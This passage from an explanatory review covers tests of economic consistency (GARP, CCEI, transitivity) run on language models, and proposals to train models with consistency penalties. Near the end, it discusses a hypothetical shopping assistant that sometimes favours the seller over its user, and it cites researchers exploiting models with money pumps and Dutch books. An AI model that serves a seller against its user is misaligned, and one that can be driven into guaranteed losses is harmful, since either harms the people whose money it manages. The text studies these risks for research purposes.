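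The independence score also penalizes models with strong preferences. By Buchanan and Foster's estimates, an extra percentage point of return, with the risk term unchanged, multiplies the odds that Gemma 4 chooses a portfolio by about 4.4. For the smaller Llama 3.1 model, the factor is 1.04. If a third option disturbed both models by the equivalent of one point of return, Gemma 4 would score 0.37 and Llama 0.98. Their actual average scores of 0.12 and 0.92 correspond to disturbances of roughly 1.8 and 4.2 points. Measured in points of return, Llama was therefore disturbed more than Gemma 4, even though Llama had the best independence score and Gemma 4 the worst.

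In another experiment, Buchanan and Foster trained three copies of the smaller Llama model to have the same attitude to risk but different strengths of preference. As the strength rose from 1 to 2 to 4, the independence score fell from 0.95 to 0.86 to 0.50. Testers comparing models should therefore also report how often the third option reverses the choice between the other two.

The protocol measures answers that a model gives without reasoning. Buchanan and Foster also let four of the models reason in writing before answering, and the position bias grew in all four. For the smaller Llama model, listing an option first had the same effect as raising its return by about 4.5 percentage points without reasoning and 14 with it.

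## Budget tests of AI models and their use in training

Researchers first gave a language model a budget test in 2023, and it scored higher than people. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*. In each question, the model divided 100 points between two goods, and the number of units a point bought changed from question to question. The goods in the four tasks were payments from two accounts with an equal chance of paying out (risk), payments today and in a month (time), payments to the model and to a stranger (sharing), and meat and tomatoes (food). The researchers ran each task 100 times, with 25 questions per run, and calculated one CCEI for each run.

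GPT-3.5 satisfied GARP in 81 to 95 of the 100 runs, depending on the task, and its mean CCEI was at least 0.997 in all four tasks. In a parallel experiment with 347 Americans, the mean CCEI ranged from 0.963 to 0.985. Random choice could hardly have produced the model's scores, since 99.9 percent of simulated random choosers violated GARP. The 100 runs all come from one model, so unlike results from 100 people, they show only how much GPT-3.5 varies under one set of instructions and provide little evidence about other language models.

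### The same budgets in different words

The standard prompt gave prices in the form "1 point = X units". When the researchers wrote "Y points = 1 unit" instead, the budgets stayed the same but the model's scores fell. The scores also fell when the model had to pick from 11 listed options on the budget line.

| Task | People, standard version | GPT-3.5, standard version | GPT-3.5, prices reworded | GPT-3.5, 11 options |
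|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Time | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Sharing | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Food | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

A short list of options can make a consistent chooser commit small violations, because the basket she wants may not be on the list. But the same changes raised people's inconsistency less than the model's, so the short lists alone don't explain the model's scores.

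Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 falls back on common phrases when a task is unfamiliar, such as "50-50 split" when the prices are reworded and "all or nothing" when it sees a list. The 50-50 split can't be the whole explanation. A model that always put 50 points on each good would have a CCEI of 1, because constant spending shares fit a utility function, so GPT-3.5 must often have done something else. A model that switches between rules can make inconsistent choices even if each rule is consistent on its own.

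### What two goods can show

With two goods, anyone who consistently shifts toward whichever good becomes relatively cheaper will satisfy GARP. GPT-3.5 did this more reliably than people. In the standard version, the rank correlation between relative prices and relative quantities averaged between −0.95 and −0.99 for the model, and between −0.67 and −0.83 for people.

GPT-3.5 may have used one arithmetic rule for every task. Chen and colleagues fitted a utility function to each task with two parameters, the weight on one of the two amounts and the chooser's willingness to trade one amount for the other. For people, the weights ranged from 0.51 to 0.74 and the willingness to trade from 0.33 to 0.98. For GPT-3.5, all eight values were between 0.46 and 0.52. When both parameters are exactly 0.5, the best choice is to divide the points in proportion to the exchange rates. For example, if a point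 buys three units of A or one of B, a chooser with 100 points puts 75 on A and 25 on B. It would be odd to want exactly the same trade-off between two accounts, between now and later, and between meat and tomatoes, but a model that divides points in proportion to the numbers in the prompt would seem to want this.

A high score on this test therefore shows an orderly response to prices, but not that the model weighed the goods against each other. The test also can't detect a cycle in which no two choices conflict, because such cycles require at least three goods. Andrews expects tests with more goods and more budgets to be more demanding.

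### Newer models

*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) repeated the risk and sharing tasks on four later models, with 100 runs of 25 budgets each. The large models were GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, and the small ones were Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and Qwen2.5 with 7 billion. In the standard version, the model answered one question at a time and could see its earlier answers. The researchers also tried putting all 25 questions in one prompt, and offering 21 options per question. Each cell gives the mean CCEI for risk, then for sharing.

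| Model | Standard version | All questions in one prompt | 21 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000, 0.994 | 0.999, 1.000 | 1.000, 0.996 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000, 0.999 | 1.000, 1.000 | 1.000, 0.994 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.953, 0.968 | 0.841, 0.756 | 0.853, 0.936 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.980, 0.994 | 0.739, 0.889 | 0.902, 0.916 |

The larger models no longer had trouble with lists, but the smaller ones did. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 already score almost 1 on the two-good test, although they are far behind the best models of late 2026. The test is therefore too easy for measuring whether their successors are more consistent.

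The models could also see their other answers in both versions. A model that repeats whatever rule it used in the first few questions will look consistent, even if it would have started with a different rule in a new conversation. Buchanan and Foster removed the conversation history from their 2026 tests of newer models, but those tests used short menus of portfolios instead of budgets.

Findings differ on whether giving a model a role affects its consistency. *Economic Rationality under Specialization* (Wen, 2025) compared plain GPT with versions given expert roles, such as biotechnology expert or economist. Andrews describes the result as a substantial fall in GARP compliance. But Wang and colleagues tried 14 personas, including occupations, and none significantly changed any model's CCEI. Chen and colleagues had also found no effect of age, sex, education or ethnicity.

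Differences in the models or in the role descriptions may explain the conflict. In principle, a role can change what a model chooses without making it less consistent. A model that plays a generous person throughout will give more away, and its choices can still fit one ranking. When Wang and colleagues had the models play games about sharing, cooperation and risk, personas significantly changed the choices in 36 percent of comparisons.

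In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) concludes that such tests are useful for diagnosing a particular system but not evidence that it has a stable utility function, because results vary with the prompt, the model version and the subject. Rawat also notes that some newer training methods don't assume that human preferences are transitive, and that no one had yet tested whether the models they produce satisfy GARP.

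### Moral questions with prices

Seror adapted the budget test to moral opinions and gave it to 39 models in October 2024. The models rated five statements from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statements were about hiding the truth to spare someone's feelings, letting machines make moral decisions, using personal data without consent for the good of society, risking harm to a few people to save many, and restricting freedom to improve general welfare.

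After one unrestricted round, each model answered 160 rounds in which its ratings had to satisfy a budget. In one round, for example, twice the first rating plus the other four had to equal 12. The ratings (3, 2, 2, 1, 1) and (1, 3, 3, 2, 2) both qualify, so agreeing two points less with the first statement allows four more points of agreement in total with the others. In other rounds, some or all of the ratings counted down from 5, so that disagreement used up the budget. In every budget round, the model chose one of 100 randomly drawn sets of ratings that qualified.

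The highest CCEI was 0.417, for an experimental version of Gemini 1.5 Flash. Each budget allows 521 sets of ratings, but the models chose from a list that included their favorite only about one time in five. The CCEI treats all 521 as available, so it can count a sensible second choice as a contradiction. The low scores therefore don't show that the models were far less consistent about morality than about money. A tester could avoid these false contradictions by counting only the listed options as rejected, though this would leave fewer comparisons.

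Seror therefore compared each model with 1,000 simulated ones that picked at random from the same lists. Seven models were more consistent than at least 95 percent of their random counterparts, and two of these, the Gemini model and Claude 3 Sonnet, were more consistent than 99 percent. If the 39 results were independent and every model answered at random, seven or more would reach the 95 percent mark only about three times in a thousand, so at least some of the models were probably not choosing at random.

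For most of the models, though, the test could not reject random choice. Some picked "Option 1" every time, which amounts to choosing at random because the order of the options was random. One Mistral model sometimes added a note that its answer was a random selection. Size didn't predict success. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters passed, while one with 405 billion scored lower than 88 percent of the random choosers it was compared with.

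Seror also estimated the ideal ratings of the seven models that passed. All were between 2.2 and 3.1, close to the middle of the scale, and Seror interprets them as mostly neutral moral views. But the budgets start from every corner of the scale, so random ratings would also average about 2.5. With such low CCEIs, it is hard to tell a moderate opinion from noise. Seror acknowledges that the estimates have limited validity because none of the models satisfied GARP.

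### A training penalty for inconsistency

Andrews proposes using these tests to train models as well as to evaluate them. Training usually requires correct answers or human judgments about which answer is better. A consistency penalty needs neither, because it compares the model's answers only with one another.

1. Give the model a role and a setting, such as buying groceries, investing retirement savings or dividing time among tasks.
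2. Draw prices at random and ask the model to allocate a budget at each set of prices.
3. Compute the CCEI of the answers by binary search.
4. Use 1 − CCEI as a penalty, alongside the other signals that guide training.
5. Repeat with other roles and settings.

When prices are random, a penalty of zero almost certainly means that GARP holds. By Afriat's theorem, some utility function then explains all the answers in the batch, and the developer doesn't have to choose that function. This guarantee covers only the batch, so the model's answers to other questions may still be inconsistent.

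The penalty should be continuous because training works by small adjustments. In example A, the model would buy (4, 2) at prices (2, 1) and (2, 4) at prices (1, 2), which gives a CCEI of 0.8 and a penalty of 0.2. Suppose an adjustment changes the first basket to (3.75, 2.5), which also costs 10. At the second prices this basket costs 8.75 instead of 8, so the CCEI rises to 0.875 and the penalty falls to 0.125. The model still violates GARP, so a pass-or-fail penalty would not reflect the improvement. The money pump index falls too, but Andrews considers its sudden jumps a drawback for training.

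A continuous penalty can still miss improvements. Suppose the same batch contains a separate contradiction that would give a CCEI of 0.9 by itself. Making it milder doesn't change the penalty while the first contradiction keeps the CCEI at 0.8, because the CCEI depends only on the worst contradiction. Training might therefore correct one contradiction at a time. Andrews proves the mathematical properties of the penalty but doesn't train a model with it, so its practical value is still unknown.

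### Penalties for expected utility and for beliefs

For choices under uncertainty, Andrews proposes a penalty based on SARSEU, the test of expected utility that pairs larger payoffs with smaller ones. The relaxed version counts a pair only if the larger payoff, multiplied by a fraction e, still exceeds the smaller one. The score E is the largest e at which the record of choices passes, and the penalty is 1 − E.

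The subject who failed SARSEU bought (4, 2) at prices (2, 1) and (10, 20) at prices (1, 2). The contradiction depends on both pairs, 4 over 2 and 20 over 10. When e is 0.5, neither pair counts, because half of 4 is not more than 2 and half of 20 is not more than 10, so E is 0.5. If she changed the second purchase to (14, 18), which costs the same, the second pair would stop counting at 14/18, or about 0.78, and the penalty would fall from 0.5 to 0.22.

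Unlike the CCEI, E equals 1 exactly when the axiom holds, even if there are ties. It also changes continuously with the payoffs, as long as they are all positive and prices stay the same. It can be computed by trying ratios between payoffs and solving a linear program for each ratio tried. An earlier index by Echenique, Imai and Saito also measures distance from expected utility, but it depends only on the order of the payoffs. Changing (10, 20) to (14, 18) keeps that order, so training on that index would not reward the improvement. As of August 2026, Andrews knew of no SARSEU tests on language models.

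A third penalty applies to stated probabilities. If a model gives a 60 percent chance of rain and a 50 percent chance of no rain, someone can bet against both and profit whatever the weather. With 50 cents staked on each bet, the guaranteed profit is 5 cents, so the penalty is 0.05. The penalty is zero exactly when the stated probabilities obey the rules of probability.

### Training on consistent histories

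Aguiar and Kashaev used GARP to create training data. They started with Chronos-2, an Amazon model that forecasts many kinds of time series but is not specialized in how shoppers respond to prices, and trained it further on the purchases of artificial consumers who satisfy GARP. Each consumer has a budget of 100 and makes 50 purchases of three goods, at prices mostly between 1 and 10. The program generates each consumer's purchases one at a time.

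1. Draw the three goods' shares of spending at random, with every division of the budget equally likely.
2. Convert the shares into quantities. A share of 30 percent at a price of 5 buys 6 units.
3. Check whether the history still satisfies GARP with the new purchase.
4. If it does, keep the purchase and move on to the next prices. If not, draw again, up to a fixed number of attempts.

An acceptable basket always exists because a history that satisfies GARP fits some utility function, and whatever that function would choose at the new prices is consistent with the earlier purchases. But the published algorithm keeps the last draw if it runs out of attempts, so some histories could contain violations. The method's advantage is that researchers don't have to choose a formula for utility, and the artificial consumers can have very different tastes.

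The researchers generated 50,000 consumers, trained the model on 40,000 and used the rest to monitor training. They left the model's original parameters unchanged and adjusted only added ones, equal to 1 or 2 percent of the total. Then they tested the model on the 154 people in the three-account experiment by Ahn and co-authors. They gave the model each person's first 35 choices and the upcoming prices, and it predicted the next 1, 5, 10 or 15 choices. They measured error as the average straight-line distance between the predicted and actual baskets.

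| Choices predicted | Random baskets | Original Chronos-2 | After GARP training | Fall in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.48 | 20.53 | 14.09 | 31% |
| 5 | 29.98 | 16.97 | 14.04 | 17% |
| 10 | 29.75 | 16.83 | 13.92 | 17% |
| 15 | 29.95 | 17.29 | 14.23 | 18% |

The retrained model was about equally accurate at every horizon. The gain was largest when predicting one choice, because the original model did worst there. When predicting ten choices, the retrained model was more accurate for 121 of the 154 people and less accurate for the other 33. Its forecasts tended to be better for people with a higher CCEI (correlation 0.46).

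These results show that the artificial histories were useful, but not that the GARP check in step 3 was the reason. Even without the check, the model would have learned from the data that people stay within their budgets and tend to buy less of a good when its price rises, because the quantity is the spending share times 100 divided by the price. Isolating the effect of GARP would require training another copy on histories generated without the check. The researchers also don't report whether the retrained model's own forecasts satisfy GARP, so the experiment provides evidence about the forecasts' accuracy but not their consistency.

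### Is the CCEI a sound training target?

Aguiar and Kashaev raise two objections to Andrews's penalty besides the CCEI's poor reliability at ranking people. The first is that the penalty may interfere with training in unexpected ways, a fair concern that only experiments can settle. The second is that someone has to choose the penalty's weight, but their own method requires similar choices, such as how many artificial consumers to generate and how long to train.

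Andrews accepts that the CCEI is inherently hard to interpret but favors it because it is continuous and easy to compute. Aguiar and Kashaev call the penalty and the artificial histories complementary. The penalty corrects contradictions as they arise during training, while the histories teach the model what consistent behavior generally looks like before it is trained on data from real people.

The better method probably depends on what the model is for. Most of the 154 people violated GARP, so a model that predicted all of their choices perfectly would have to reproduce those violations. A strong consistency penalty could make a model built to predict choices less accurate. A model that makes purchases for someone does not need to reproduce such violations, so a direct penalty makes more sense there.

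### Consistent pursuit of a bad objective

Neither method distinguishes a good objective from a bad one. A model that always spends 90 percent of a hospital's budget on advertising and the rest on medicine has a CCEI of 1, because its budget shares are constant. The penalty would therefore give the developer no reason to change the model.

Training for consistency could even make a model worse. A shopping assistant that sometimes favors its user and sometimes favors the seller will often contradict itself. The penalty for inconsistency would fall to zero if the assistant always favored either one, so the rest of its training has to determine which. Andrews therefore presents the penalties as a supplement to human feedback and other signals.

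The artificial consumers have the same limitation, because their tastes come from random draws. This matters little for a forecasting model, because researchers can check its forecasts against what people actually bought. It would matter much more if a developer used similar histories to train a model that spends other people's money.

Consistency makes a model's objective easier to examine. If its choices satisfy the axioms, researchers can work out which utility functions fit those choices and ask whether anyone would want a model to have those preferences. In the sharing task, Chen and colleagues estimated that GPT-3.5's choices gave its own payment a weight of 0.51, compared with 0.74 in people's choices. Giving a stranger's payment almost the same weight as one's own may be admirable in a donor, but most people don't want that from an assistant that manages their savings.

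## Transitivity and coherence tests of language models' preferences

Researchers test a language model's preferences by asking it to choose between two outcomes at a time, because most of the outcomes they want to ask about, such as curing diseases or preventing wars, have no prices from which to construct a budget. Since 2025 they have done this with lists of up to 500 outcomes, and they disagree about the results. Some conclude that large models each have one coherent set of preferences. Others think that a single model has several sets, or that much of the apparent preference comes from the wording and order of the questions.

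### Utilities for 500 outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models on 500 short descriptions of events, such as the model receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. Each question described two events and asked which the model would prefer. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers into one choice rate. They couldn't ask about all 124,750 pairs, so a program picked the comparisons likely to be most informative.

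They then fitted a version of Thurstone's model, which assumes that the chooser draws a utility for each outcome from a normal distribution on every trial. Outcome x has its own mean, μₓ, and its own standard deviation, σₓ, and

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability. A larger standard deviation brings the choice rate closer to one half. The means put all the outcomes in a single ranking, and the fit shows how well that ranking, with its noise, accounts for the answers.

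In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples were cyclic, compared with the 25 percent expected if choices were made by coin flips. Models that did worse on MMLU, a broad exam, had more cycles and weaker preferences. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that coherent values emerge as models grow.

The fall in cycles is good evidence that larger models answer more consistently, but the list of options made low cycle rates easy to reach. It includes 17 sums of money, from $1 to $100 million, and a model that prefers more money to less will rank any three of them without a cycle. Cycles occur mainly among options of similar value, and a long, varied list contains relatively few triples of such options.

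### Tversky's gambles again

Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, applied statistical tests that psychologists had developed for people to ten Llama 2 and Llama 3 models. Five were base models, which only continue text, and five were chat models, which Meta had trained further to answer users. The models were given five sets of five gambles, including Tversky's. Each model chose between every pair within a set 20 times, ten in each order, in each of six formats, for a total of 60,000 choices across all models. The formats gave chances as fractions or percentages, and prizes with a dollar sign, the word "dollars" or neither.

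For every model, set and format, they calculated one Bayes factor for weak stochastic transitivity and one for the mixture model, in which the chooser always has a ranking but the ranking can change. Only 11 of the 600 Bayes factors were substantial evidence against transitivity, and ten of those were against the mixture model. All 11 came from chat models, including seven from the smaller Llama 3. Six came from the format that used percentages with a dollar sign.

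A model with no preferences would have matched the base models' good result. Suppose it always picks the gamble listed first. When the two orders are combined, it has chosen each gamble in a pair in 10 of 20 trials, so every rate is one half and every triangle sum is 0.5, below the limit of 1. The mixture model allows only about 5 percent of all possible combinations of rates for five options, but these include nearly all the combinations that could plausibly have produced such even splits. The Bayes factor is therefore about 19 to 1 in favor of the mixture model. For weak transitivity it is 1 to 1, because each true rate is as likely to be above one half as below it.

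Song and colleagues found that the mixture model consistently described the base models best, as one would expect if those models answered mostly by position or at random. The chat models may have failed more often simply because they had real preferences between the gambles.

### Moral choices and the effect of averaging

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) avoided sampling error in *Do large language models rank moral values?* by reading the answer probabilities directly. They asked five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which of two wrongs was worse. Each wrong violated one of seven moral principles, such as loyalty, fairness or care for people's physical well-being. The wrongs came in six groups of seven, from severe to mild, and each model compared every pair within a group in both orders. This gave 12 sets of 21 comparisons per model, or 60 sets in all.

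| Condition | All models, out of 60 sets | GPT-5.2, out of 12 sets |
|---|---|---|
| One ranking, followed at least half the time on every pair | 36 | 10 |
| One ranking, followed at least 90 percent of the time on every pair | 8 | 6 |
| A mixture of rankings | 13 | 5 |

Coin flips would produce a ranking only about one time in 416, because only 5,040 of the roughly 2.1 million possible sets of answers fit one. The low figure for mixtures is less serious than it looks, because the test allowed no error. A model that picks A over B 99 percent of the time, B over C 99 percent and A over C 97 percent fails, since 0.99 + 0.99 − 0.97 = 1.01. An experiment on people could not distinguish so small a violation from sampling error.

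The effect of order is harder to excuse. Swapping the order of the two wrongs in each question changed the ranking, or whether the answers formed a ranking at all, in 26 of 30 cases. In one group of seven wrongs, Grok ranked the violation of physical care worst with one order and second least bad with the other.

Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's 12 probabilities for every pair of principles. The averages for four of the five models satisfied both weak transitivity and the mixture model, and they gave nearly identical rankings. Gemini was one of the four, although none of its 12 separate sets fit the mixture model. For each of the other three, the ranking from the averages matched none of the rankings from its separate sets.

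Averaging choice rates over the two orders of the options can hide cycles, even when every set of options contains one. If reversing the order also reverses the cycle, each average rate is one half, which satisfies every transitivity condition. Mazeika et al. and Song et al. combined the two orders before looking for cycles, so their results can't rule this out.

But averaging can also reveal a real preference. If a model has a mild general view that injuring people is worse than disloyalty, and the details of each story also affect its answers, averaging over many stories will reveal that view. The shared ranking may also reflect the stories themselves, because people had rated the violations of physical care as more severe than the violations of loyalty in all six groups.

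### Better and worse versions of an outcome

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) say that fitting a utility function to a fixed list of choices is a fairly weak test. They wanted to know whether a model's preferences extend to new cases. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B.

The researchers took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each by changing a single property, forming a seven-step "ladder" with the original. GPT-5.5 then audited 146 ladders, and 100 passed. The tested model chose between the outcome at each step and each of the same 30 unrelated statements, ten times in each order. For each ladder and statement, the researchers plotted how often the model chose the ladder's outcome at each step. A curve passed only if this rate never fell from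 one step to the next better one.

On average, 59.5 percent of curves passed, with results for the 16 model configurations ranging from 10.1 to 80.1 percent. When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they picked the better one 97.3 percent of the time, but they often didn't carry this preference over to comparisons with something else.

The criterion is strict because a curve fails if it falls at any of its six steps. If each step had the same independent chance of not falling, a pass rate of 59.5 percent would imply a chance of about 92 percent per step. For the best configuration, Opus 4.6 with reasoning, it would be about 96 percent.

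Chance could also cause many falls in the observed rate if the 20 trials were independent. If the true rate were one half at two neighboring steps, the observed rate would fall 44 percent of the time. If the true rate rose from 0.5 to 0.6, the observed rate would still fall about 21 percent of the time. But the researchers set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's answers, to zero. A model then tends to repeat its answer to the same prompt, so sampling error explains less than it would if the trials were independent.

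Zero temperature creates a different problem by turning tiny differences in preference into complete reversals. Suppose the log odds of choosing the ladder's outcome at the seven steps are −2, −1, 0.05, −0.05, 1, 2 and 3. Between the third and fourth steps, the rate of choosing that outcome dips from 0.51 to 0.49 at a temperature of 1, but drops from 1 to 0 at zero temperature. Ajayi and colleagues describe two measures that would help separate noise from serious reversals, but they report no values for them.

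The criterion is lenient in that a completely flat curve passes. This can be reasonable, since even the best version of a small gift should lose to world peace, but it makes the scores hard to compare.

| Model | Curves that pass, without and with reasoning | Curves with a significant upward trend, without and with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0%, 80.1% | 63.5%, 58.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5%, 70.7% | 79.1%, 75.8% |
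| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9%, 74.0% | 89.6%, 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1%, 74.3% | 82.3%, 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3%, 58.6% | 77.2%, 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3%, 58.2% | 86.1%, 76.8% |

With reasoning, at least 22 percent of Opus's curves passed without a significant upward trend. Reasoning raised the pass rate in five of these six models, by up to 33 percentage points for GPT-5.4 Nano, and Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes preferences more coherent. But in all six models it also reduced the share of curves with an upward trend, so part of the gain may come from curves that became flatter.

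The results count against a simple rule that bigger models are more coherent. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than both the smaller Nano and the full GPT-5.4, whether or not the models reasoned. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 60.0 percent, slightly above the full GPT-5.4 with reasoning. These results don't overturn Mazeika and colleagues' finding about cycles, which was based on more model sizes and an easier question.

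GLM-4.5 Base has the lowest score, 10.1 percent, and the average without it is 62.8 percent. Ajayi and colleagues read this model's answers from its probabilities, which almost never tie, so even a tiny dip would make a curve fail. They instead suggest that the score is low because the model's preferences ran in the wrong direction. That is hard to reconcile with their trend test, which they describe as a test for an upward trend and which was significant for 87 percent of the model's curves.

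Some of the ladders may also be flawed. GPT-5.5 checked whether each step changed only the intended property, and only nine of the 146 ladders passed at every step. The check was inconclusive for another 115, which the researchers did not exclude for that reason. They also argue that models are least coherent on topics where people disagree, such as religion and personal freedom, but those categories contain only one and three ladders, respectively.

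Even after these allowances, some of the reversals are probably real. On 95 percent of ladders, knowing the step helped predict choices the researchers had held back, so the models did respond to the improvements. But the average of 59.5 percent doesn't mean that two fifths of a model's preferences are incoherent.

### Several rankings in one model

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, propose that a model's choices look inconsistent because it draws on several rankings, each consistent. They tested seven open-weight models on four lists of 50 items. The models judged which joke was funnier, which person a self-driving car should sacrifice, which city had more people and which isotope had the longer half-life. Each model compared all 1,225 pairs on each list, in both orders and in four wordings.

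Their first step was to test whether one noisy ranking could account for the answers.

1. Give each item a score, its average win rate against all the others.
2. Find the curve that best predicts the win rate in each pair from the gap between the two scores. The curve can have any shape, as long as it never falls as the gap grows.
3. Simulate 1,000 sets of answers from this curve.
4. Compare how far the real and simulated answers fall short of strong stochastic transitivity.

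For example, if A beats B 80 percent of the time, B beats C 70 percent and A beats C only 60 percent, the shortfall is 0.2. In all 28 combinations of model and task, the average shortfall was statistically significantly larger in the real answers than in the simulated ones, even within a single wording and order. Some of these differences were trivially small, with the typical excess ranging from 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 on cities to 0.092 for OLMo 3 on the car dilemmas.

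Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ranking can explain the choices. Their argument relies on the false claim that every random utility model implies strong stochastic transitivity. The implication holds when the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every item, but it can fail badly when some items are noisier than others, as with the restaurant that someone loves or hates depending on her mood. The model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted gives each outcome its own standard deviation, so it can violate strong transitivity while keeping a single ranking of means, yet Chawla and colleagues list it among the models they say they have refuted. Their own mixture of rankings is also a random utility model, so if the claim were true, their test would refute the explanation they prefer too.

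The test is evidence against the Bradley–Terry model and any other model in which the win rate depends only on the difference between two scores. The result is still compatible with a single ranking in which some items are noisier or some pairs are harder to compare. A majority cycle would be stronger evidence against a single ranking, and the paper reports one. More often than not, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. But this is one triple out of 19,600, chosen as an illustration.

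The labels may also have caused some of the inconsistency. Chawla and colleagues named the options with random letters to prevent bias, but in their published algorithm each pair keeps the same two letters in every wording and order. If a model found all the jokes equally funny and always picked the letter that comes first in the alphabet, about a quarter of its triples would be cyclic. Repeating the questions wouldn't reveal the problem, because the model would give the same answer every time it saw a given pair.

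Their alternative model works in two stages. For each comparison, the language model draws one of up to five lists of scores, each with its own probability. If it draws list k, it picks item i over item j with probability

αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ)/(1 + e^(θⱼₖ − θᵢₖ))

Here θᵢₖ is the score of item i on list k, and αₖ is the chance that the model chooses either item with equal probability, regardless of the scores. The researchers summarize the result as an effective number of rankings. Two equally likely rankings count as 2, while a 90–10 split counts as about 1.4.

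The effective number ranged from 1 to 4.9. It was 1.00 in eight of the 28 combinations, including Gemma 4 on the car dilemmas, although all 28 had failed the test of strong transitivity. So even by Chawla and colleagues' own method, failing that test does not prove that a model has several rankings.

Chawla and colleagues got better evidence by fitting the mixture to four fifths of the pairs and predicting the rest. It usually did as well as or better than a single Bradley–Terry ranking, with the largest gains for half-lives and the car dilemmas. Letter bias can't explain these gains, because it wouldn't help to predict pairs left out of the fitting, but unequal noise might explain them. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver as the third-largest city on two lists and 41st on the list that it used most. A very uncertain score for Denver would produce much the same answers, but Chawla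 and colleagues didn't compare the mixture with a model that allows for unequal noise.

Choice rates also don't uniquely determine the rankings. If a model chooses each option in every pair half the time, its choices could come from an equal mix of the ranking A, B, C and its reverse, from an equal mix of B, A, C and its reverse, or from coin flips. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent evidence that the rankings exist inside the models.

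### Choices between gambles

A model can rank outcomes consistently and still choose badly between gambles on them. To fit expected utility, its choices must satisfy continuity and independence as well as completeness and transitivity. Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Many people violate independence in Allais's example.

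In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), Tak and co-authors tested language models on all four axioms. According to Andrews, violations were widespread, but models that used additional reasoning complied substantially better. That agrees with most of the pass rates in the ladder study.

Violations can be costly if a model handles money. Andrews cites Chadwick and others, who exploited language models with money pumps and with Dutch books, which are combinations of bets that guarantee a loss.

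### Models as judges of text

Developers often use one language model to judge the answers of others, and a cycle in the judge's preferences can change the published result. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) assembled 1.3 million human comparisons of long answers and tested how well language models could stand in for the human judges, including whether the models' preferences were transitive. Cycles are probably more common when models judge answers than among Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes, because two competent answers to the same question are usually much closer in quality than two events picked from a list of 500.

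Many leaderboards save time by comparing each system only with a fixed baseline. Suppose a judge prefers system A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 60 percent of the time. With A as the baseline, C scores 60 percent and B scores 40, so C ranks above B. With B as the baseline, A ranks above C, and with C as the baseline, B ranks above A. Chawla and colleagues cite Xu and co-authors, who found that cycles in judges' preferences make rankings depend on the baseline. Comparing every pair of systems removes this dependence, and in the example it correctly produces a three-way tie.

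Style may cause some of the cycles. Tripathi and colleagues took answers that a judge had rejected and rewrote them to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The judge's preference then reversed in about 35 percent of cases, compared with 9 percent when it scored each answer separately. A judge that considers style only when two answers seem about equally accurate can cycle in the way Tversky predicted for gambles.

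### One utility, several rankings or artifacts of the prompt

A single noisy utility function describes well how large models choose between very different outcomes. It explains why their preferences rarely form cycles on a long, varied list and why they nearly always prefer the better of two versions of the same outcome. It also predicts that most inconsistencies involve options of similar value. Such near-ties may account for some of the changes Wasson and colleagues saw when they reversed the order, since swapping two neighbors is enough to change a ranking of seven wrongs.

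It can't easily explain Grok's near-complete reversal, which is strong evidence for artifacts because the researchers changed only the order. Artifacts can't explain all the results either, because a model that answered by position or letter would not prefer the better step of a ladder 97 percent of the time. Most plausibly, these models have a rough ranking of outcomes, and the prompt determines many of the close choices.

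The case for several rankings is weaker for now, because its main support is that it predicts better than a model that was already too simple. A more direct test would follow Birnbaum's advice for people and look at which answers occur together. A language model that switches between the ranking A, B, C and its reverse should produce one of the two whenever it answers all three comparisons in a single reply, whereas independent coin flips would produce all eight patterns of answers equally often. The tester would have to keep the model from matching its earlier answers, which she could do by letting it reason about the options once and then asking each question separately from a copy of that reasoning.
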